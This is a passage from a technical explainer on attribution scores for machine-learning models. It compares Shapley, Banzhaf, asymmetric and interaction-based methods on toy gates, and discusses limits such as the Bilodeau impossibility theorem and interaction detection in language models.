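For comparison, each ball's Shapley value for the same draws is one half when the baseline is neither colour, however rare the ball is. If we instead average over what Joe might have drawn, the green ball's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(1-p)(1+q)$ for AND and $\tfrac12(1-p)(1-q)$ for OR. The table uses a 10% chance of green and a 90% chance of blue.

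| | AND, green | AND, blue | OR, green | OR, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, neither colour as baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, average over possible draws | 0.855 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Icard and colleagues' measure | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Averaging over possible draws makes the Shapley value give more credit to the rarer ball under AND, as people do. Under OR it doesn't match people's judgements, because it gives both balls the same score, which rises as green gets rarer. The Shapley formula for OR is exactly half of another measure that Morris and colleagues tested, so it has the same correlation with people's ratings. Icard and colleagues' measure fitted those ratings significantly better, with a correlation of 0.64, although it missed some sharp changes in the ratings when one colour was certain.

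The effect of rules is even harder to reproduce with a Shapley value. In another story that Icard and colleagues discuss, a professor and an administrative assistant take the last pens from a receptionist's desk. People are more inclined to say that the professor caused the shortage if professors aren't allowed to take pens. The rule changes neither how often professors take pens nor how many pens there are, so a payoff function built from these facts gives the same scores with or without it.

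These findings are consistent with the equal split between fever and cough. Lundberg and colleagues asked people to divide a total, while Icard and colleagues asked them to rate one cause, and people can agree strongly that each of two events caused an outcome. *Plural Causes* (2026) also reports that people sometimes select more than one cause as important. But a reader who takes the highest score to mean "this was the cause" is using an idea of cause that depends on what is normal, which a score with a fixed baseline leaves out. People would probably name the signal if the gate is nearly always open, like the oxygen, but might well name the gate if it rarely opens, like the moneybag in the LSTM game.

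### Questions that the scores cannot answer

A better chart or more training might have helped in these studies, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the scores can help answer some questions about what a model does when one input changes within a chosen range around its actual value. Examples include whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the output would respond at all.

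Suppose a model uses the dose of a drug to predict a patient's chance of recovery. The patient takes 40 milligrams, and the baseline dose is 20 or 60 milligrams with equal probability.

| Dose | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 0% | 60% |
| 40 mg | 50% | 50% |
| 60 mg | 60% | 0% |

Straight lines connect the points. The baseline average is 30% for both models, so the dose scores +20 percentage points in both. A slightly higher dose would improve the prediction in model A and worsen it in model B.

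If a reader who sees +20 answers "improve" with probability $r$, the reader is right with probability $r$ for model A and $1-r$ for model B. These add up to 1 whatever the reader does, as they would with a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a statistical test that uses only the scores. The test's specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among models of the first kind, and its sensitivity is the lowest among models of the second kind. For any scores that satisfy efficiency and linearity,

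$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A perfect test would reach 2.

The proof works the same way as the example. Whatever the curve does near the patient's dose, raising or lowering it elsewhere changes the baseline average and can produce any score. The argument also covers models with many inputs, because such a model can ignore all but one of them, and the two axioms then force that input's score to equal the output minus its average. Any two behaviours that a reader wants to tell apart can therefore have the same score.

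Besides a flexible class of models, the theorem requires an input that is continuous or at least takes many values, and a baseline that puts some weight outside the range the reader is asking about. It doesn't apply if the reader knows that the model is linear, or that a volume slider multiplies a voice. In the slider case, the reader can predict the effect of moving the slider from the formula and doesn't need the scores. The theorem matters for a gate inside a model whose form the reader doesn't know.

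Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone couldn't establish this conclusion, not that it was false. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient (the slope of the output at the actual input) reliably shows whether the output responds. Shapley scores and integrated gradients can fail even for such small changes because they also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline.

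The average-case failures occur even in very simple models. For $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and for a range of baselines, the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign (positive where the output is falling, or negative where it is rising) for a quarter to a half of the models.

The researchers then tested trained neural networks on the eight tabular and image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 cases. They moved one input up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see whether raising it was better than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Then they tried to predict the answers from the scores, using 40 cut-offs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. On simple tabular data, the gradient, a smoothed version of it and LIME could do better. On images, all the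 methods were about as good as guessing, so the two axioms can't be the whole explanation there.

The study had no human participants and did not examine gates or interactions separately. It used a fixed cut-off in place of a reader's judgment, whereas a real reader might also know something about the subject. Still, it shows that the problem isn't limited to specially constructed curves.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings when inputs are strongly correlated. Several models can then fit the data equally well but rank the same inputs in different orders. No single ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and cover all the inputs. A reader could interpret one model's ranking correctly and still find that it changes after retraining.

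Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the drug, comparing the predictions at 39 and 41 milligrams shows whether a slightly higher dose would help.

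## One gate scored by methods that give up an axiom or report interactions

Suppose a voice at level 12 passes through two volume sliders in a row, both fully up. The output is $f = g_1 g_2 s$, with $g_1 = g_2 = 1$ and $s = 12$, and all three baselines are 0. The players are the voice and the two sliders. The output is 0 if any of them is at its baseline, so the payoff is 12 for the full set and 0 for every other set. The Shapley value gives each player 4. Anyone who finds this unhelpful can give up one of the axioms that force equal shares, or report the 12 as a joint effect instead of dividing it.

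The table shows how the single-player scores change when we give up an axiom.

| Method | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $s$ | Sum | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | none |
| Banzhaf value | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | efficiency |
| Leave-one-out effect | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | efficiency |
| Sliders join first | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | symmetry |
| Voice joins first | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | symmetry |

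### Scores that don't sum to the output

The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every set of the other players. Each player here can join four sets: the empty set, either of the others alone, or both together. It adds 12 when it joins both others and nothing otherwise, so its Banzhaf value is 12/4 = 3. The Shapley value puts a weight of 1/3 on the set containing both others, and the leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on it.

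All three are semivalues, which weight a set only by its size. Liu and colleagues treat semivalues as part of a larger family, probabilistic values, whose weights can also differ from player to player. In this gate, every semivalue gives each player a score of 12 times the weight on the set of the other two players. Changing the weights can move the three scores together anywhere from 0 to 12, but the voice and the sliders always get the same score.

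The leave-one-out effects correctly show that losing any one player would silence the room. Computing them takes only one run with every player present and one more with each player removed in turn. But the effects add up to 36, so someone used to scores that sum to the output might think the voice accounts for only a third of the sound.

A Banzhaf value of 3 means that adding this player would raise the output by 3 on average if a coin toss decided whether each of the other two players was present. The scores sum to 9, which is 3 less than the output, so a reader might look for a fourth player. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, show that when $m$ players produce something only together, each gets $1/2^{m-1}$ of it, so the shortfall grows with the size of the gate. If a lender requires ten conditions, each has a Banzhaf value of about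 0.002, and all ten together account for only 0.02 of an output of 1. Rescaling the scores to sum to the output would bring back the Shapley value's equal shares.

The Banzhaf value separates some gates that have the same Shapley values. If any two of the three players were enough to produce the 12, each player's Banzhaf value would be 6. If each player added 4 independently, it would be 4. The Shapley value is 4 in both cases. But if any one player were enough, the Banzhaf value would be 3, the same as for the AND-gate, so a reader still couldn't tell an AND-gate from an OR-gate.

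The Banzhaf value also behaves better than the Shapley value when two players merge, because the merged pair gets the sum of its members' scores. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) describe this property, called 2-efficiency, in *Faith-Shap*. If we treat the two sliders as one player, their Banzhaf value stays at 3 + 3 = 6, whereas their Shapley value falls from 8 to 6. However, the voice's Banzhaf value doubles from 3 to 6, even though only the list of players has changed.

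Computing Shapley or Banzhaf values exactly generally requires all $2^n$ payoffs, which is eight here and more than a million for 20 players, so researchers usually estimate them from a sample of sets. Liu and colleagues point out that the same sample can be used to estimate several kinds of score, because only the weights differ. Someone who has estimated Shapley values this way can therefore add Banzhaf values without running the model again.

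### Scores that depend on a chosen order

If the sliders join first, nothing comes out until the voice joins, so the voice gets all 12, as it does under the signal-take-all rule. If the voice joins first, whichever slider joins last gets the 12. Each slider is last in one of the two possible orders, so on average each slider gets 6 and the voice gets 0.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, generalise this by letting the user choose how much weight each order gets. The scores still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. In this gate, each player's score is 12 times the total weight on the orders in which it comes last. The user can therefore split the 12 into any non-negative shares, and the split reflects only the chosen weights.

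The choice makes sense if it reflects a real sequence of events. If an engineer raised both sliders before the speaker arrived, 0, 0 and 12 are the amounts each step added. If the speaker was already talking and the engineer then raised the sliders in an unknown order, 6, 6 and 0 would be a reasonable summary. As before, a score of zero doesn't mean the player didn't matter, since removing it would silence the room.

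Frye and colleagues intend the order to come from what the user knows about causes in the data, not about the steps inside a model. One version puts known causes before their effects, and another does the reverse. The user needn't know every causal relationship, since all orders consistent with what is known can get equal weight. In the R and Python software described in *shapr* (2025), the user likewise specifies a full or partial causal order. For causal Shapley values, a related method, the user must also say which groups of features are subject to confounding, meaning that a hidden common cause may explain their correlation.

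Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helps to predict several of the later features. They used a conditional payoff function, so an early feature gets credit for what it reveals about later ones. But in the gate, which has a fixed baseline, a player that joins early gets no credit. Putting causes first can therefore raise or lower their scores, depending on the payoff function.

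An order can also reduce the amount of computation. With the four census features first, the calculation involves at most 271 different sets instead of 4,096. A single complete order of $n$ players requires only $n + 1$ payoffs. But a conditional payoff function is itself hard to compute because it has to be learned from the data.

Weighted Shapley values, which split each dividend in proportion to fixed weights, also break symmetry. If the voice has twice the weight of each slider, each slider scores 3 and the voice scores 6. Halving the credit at each multiplication gives the same scores if the network multiplies the sliders together first.

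### Why uniqueness needs symmetry

In their 2017 paper on SHAP, Lundberg and Lee argued that symmetry was redundant because three other conditions determined the Shapley value. These conditions were that the scores sum correctly, that missing inputs score zero, and that an input's score not fall if its marginal contributions stay the same or rise.

Sundararajan and Najmi disprove this with a product of three inputs, $x_1 x_2 x_3$, all equal to 1. They add the inputs in a fixed order and give each one its marginal contribution. The scores are 0, 0 and 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each input 1/3. In the studio gate, the same method gives 0, 0 and 12.

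This method meets all three conditions. The marginal contributions in a single order always sum to the change in output, and a missing input adds nothing. Each score is a marginal contribution to one fixed set, so it can't fall if none of the input's marginal contributions fall. The method violates only symmetry, so a reader who doubts that a slider and a voice should count as equals can reject the equal split without giving up the other conditions.

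### Reporting the joint effect

The Harsanyi dividends assign all 12 to the group of three and 0 to each single player and each pair. A reader who sees the whole list can infer that no smaller group produces anything and that removing any player removes all the sound. The reader can't infer this from the term for the group of three alone, because that term would also be 12 if any one player could produce the sound without the others. In that case, each single player's dividend would be 12 and each pair's would be −12.

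The full list has $2^n - 1$ terms, which is seven here and more than a million for 20 players. Most interaction methods therefore report only groups up to a chosen size, often pairs. The four Shapley axioms extend naturally to groups, but Tsai and colleagues note that the extended axioms no longer determine a unique method, so researchers have to add another condition.

The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, gives every group below the maximum size its own dividend and shares the effects of larger groups among the groups of maximum size. If the maximum size is two, each single player in the gate gets 0. To score a pair, we take the joint effect of its members when they join the players that precede both, and average it over all orders. This effect is 12 if the third player comes before both and 0 otherwise. The third player comes first in a third of the orders, so each pair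 gets 4.

An older method, the Shapley interaction index, treats the pair as a single player when ordering the players. The third player now comes first in half the orders, so each pair gets 6. The pairs' scores add up to 18, and the single players keep their Shapley values of 4, so the total is 30. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that this inflates the interaction.

Faith-Shap instead looks for the scores that best reproduce the payoffs. The prediction for a set is the sum of the scores of all the single players and pairs inside it, and the method minimises a weighted sum of squared errors while matching the baseline and the full output exactly. By symmetry, the gate needs just one score $a$ for each single player and one score $b$ for each pair. Matching the full output requires

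$$3a + 3b = 12, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = 4 - a.$$

The prediction is $a$ for a set of one player and $2a + b = a + 4$ for a set of two, while the true payoff is 0 for both. There are three sets of each size, and with three players they all have the same weight, so we minimise

$$a^2 + (a+4)^2.$$

The minimum is at $a = -2$, which makes $b = 6$. The method predicts −2 for one player, 2 for two and 12 for three. Its total squared error is 24, half that of the Shapley-Taylor scores, which wrongly predict 4 for every pair.

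| Method | Each single player | Each pair | Group of three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Shapley interaction index, up to pairs | 4 | 6 | not reported | 30 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 4 | not reported | 12 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −2 | 6 | not reported | 12 |

### What a limit of pairs hides

The Shapley-Taylor scores satisfy symmetry and efficiency, and each player's score of zero correctly shows that no player produces anything alone. But the pairs' scores of 4 wrongly suggest that any two players would produce some sound. The scores are also the same for a gate in which any two players are enough.

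| What produces the 12 | Effect of removing one player | Shapley value | Shapley-Taylor, single / pair | Faith-Shap, single / pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three players together | 12 | 4 | 0 / 4 | −2 / 6 |
| Any two players | 0 | 4 | 0 / 4 | 4 / 0 |
| Any one player | 0 | 4 | 12 / −8 | 10 / −6 |
| Each player adds 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 |

Removing one player has opposite effects in the top two rows, but their Shapley-Taylor scores are identical. When any two players are enough, a pair has a joint effect of 12 if its members join first and −12 if the third player is already there. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the average is again 4. Dhamdhere and colleagues' formulas also give matching scores for larger versions, in which the output needs either all the players or at least half of them. In the three-player case, scoring groups of up to three would give the two rows different scores.

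Faith-Shap separates the top two rows but does not distinguish the second from the fourth. It reports no interaction when any two players are enough, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the players' effects add up. A reader could also take its score of −2 in the gate to mean that a slider on its own reduces the sound. The scores are best read together, as an approximation to the payoffs of different sets.

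Tsai and colleagues give a case where Shapley-Taylor does worse. Eleven people work on a task that takes at least two of them. Each person adds 1, but each pair loses 0.1 because its members get in each other's way. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which suggests that the members of a pair help each other. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Shapley-Taylor goes wrong because it scores each person only by what they would produce alone, which is nothing in this task.

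Faith-Shap can also take fewer model runs to estimate because it is a regression. For film reviews cut to 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 runs to estimate pairwise interactions to a set accuracy, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley-Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. They estimated the other two by sampling orderings, so part of the difference may come from the estimation method.

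### Interactions in language models

Interaction scores are useful for language because words often change each other's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, although hiding "never" turns the sentence into a negative review. *SPEX* reports the two words as an interaction.

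*SPEX* can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. A text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five, far too many to test individually. *SPEX* assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. It hides words in patterns based on an error-correcting code, then uses the changes in the output to work out which groups are responsible, much as a receiver locates errors in a garbled message.

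For 100 inputs, this still takes about 20,000 model runs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced that number about tenfold after noticing that large interactions usually come with interactions among their subgroups. They run the language model on a sample of partly hidden texts, train decision trees to predict its outputs, and extract the interactions from the trees.

Both methods describe interactions with Fourier terms $F(T)$, one for each group $T$, which reproduce the payoffs:

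$$v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

For the studio gate, $F(T)$ is 1.5 for the empty group and each pair, and −1.5 for each single player and the group of three. Butler and colleagues list formulas that convert these terms into other scores. For the gate, they give

$$\text{Banzhaf} = -2(-1.5) = 3, \qquad \text{Shapley} = -2\Bigl(-1.5 - \tfrac{1.5}{3}\Bigr) = 4, \qquad \text{triple's dividend} = -8(-1.5) = 12.$$

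A researcher who has estimated the Fourier terms can therefore calculate the other scores without running the model again. But the terms are easy to misread. A pure three-way gate has a term for every subgroup, each as large as the term for all three inputs, even though no subgroup produces anything on its own. So the pattern that Butler and colleagues found in language models doesn't show that the smaller groups have effects of their own.

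To keep the results readable, *ProxySPEX* retains only the largest terms, and about 200 were enough in its tests on film reviews and image captions. Dropping terms can change the kind of gate the reader sees. In the studio gate, for example, dropping the term for the group of three leaves a function in which each pair has a dividend of 6 instead of 0.

Butler and colleagues also looked for interactions between attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using its accuracy on history questions as the payoff. When they removed heads in three groups of layers, the model kept more of its accuracy if they chose the heads using interactions than if they added up separate scores for each head. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. This is good evidence that heads work together, but the scores don't show which head acts as a gate and which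 carries the signal.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also train decision trees, but extract the scores faster. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than *ProxySPEX* across 54 datasets and can handle thousands of inputs. It can also use the sampled payoffs to correct errors in the trees. For groups of up to $k$ inputs, this correction is reliable only if the number of samples is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. With $n = 100$ inputs, pairs need far more than 100 samples and groups of three need far more than 10,000. They therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For larger problems, scores for a three-way gate depend mostly on how well the trees have learned the gate.

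In small problems, interactions can be computed exactly by testing every combination of components. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this for five components that developers can add to a language-model agent, which gives 32 combinations. It reports 183 violations of diminishing returns, where a component adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Repeatedly adding whichever component helps most is therefore unreliable. In the studio gate, this strategy would fail at the first step because no player produces anything alone.

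### What to report with the scores

Reported interactions still depend on the baseline, and so does the size of the groups that interact. If both sliders have a baseline of 1, the voice's dividend is 12 and there is no interaction. If both have a baseline of 0.5, the 12 splits into four dividends of 3: one for the voice alone, one for the voice paired with each slider, and one for all three together.

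Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use scores of this kind. It builds on five choices that determine a score:

- the payoff function
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input, for methods such as integrated gradients
- the range of altered inputs that the method tries
- the rule for passing relevance backwards through a network

These five choices don't cover the grouping of players or the largest interaction reported, and both can change the apparent mechanism.

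Zheng and colleagues trace differences between a group's score and its members' scores to interactions that involve only part of the group, and propose three measures of whether a group makes a sensible unit. Their score for the two sliders as a group is 8, the sum of the separate Shapley values. Recomputing the Shapley value with the sliders as one player gives 6, so a score labeled only "sliders" is ambiguous.

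It would also help to report how well the scores reproduce the payoffs. Kang and colleagues measure this with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average payoff. For the studio gate, it is about −0.90 for the Shapley values, 0.62 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.81 for Faith-Shap and 1 for the full list of dividends. The negative figure would show readers that adding up Shapley values is a poor way to predict the payoff when some players are missing. Reporting $R^2$ would also help readers tell a sum from the case where any two players are enough, which they can't do from the Faith-Shap scores alone. Those scores have an $R^2$ of 1 for the sum but only 0.67 for the other case. For long texts, this check takes extra model runs, and Kang and colleagues used 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text.
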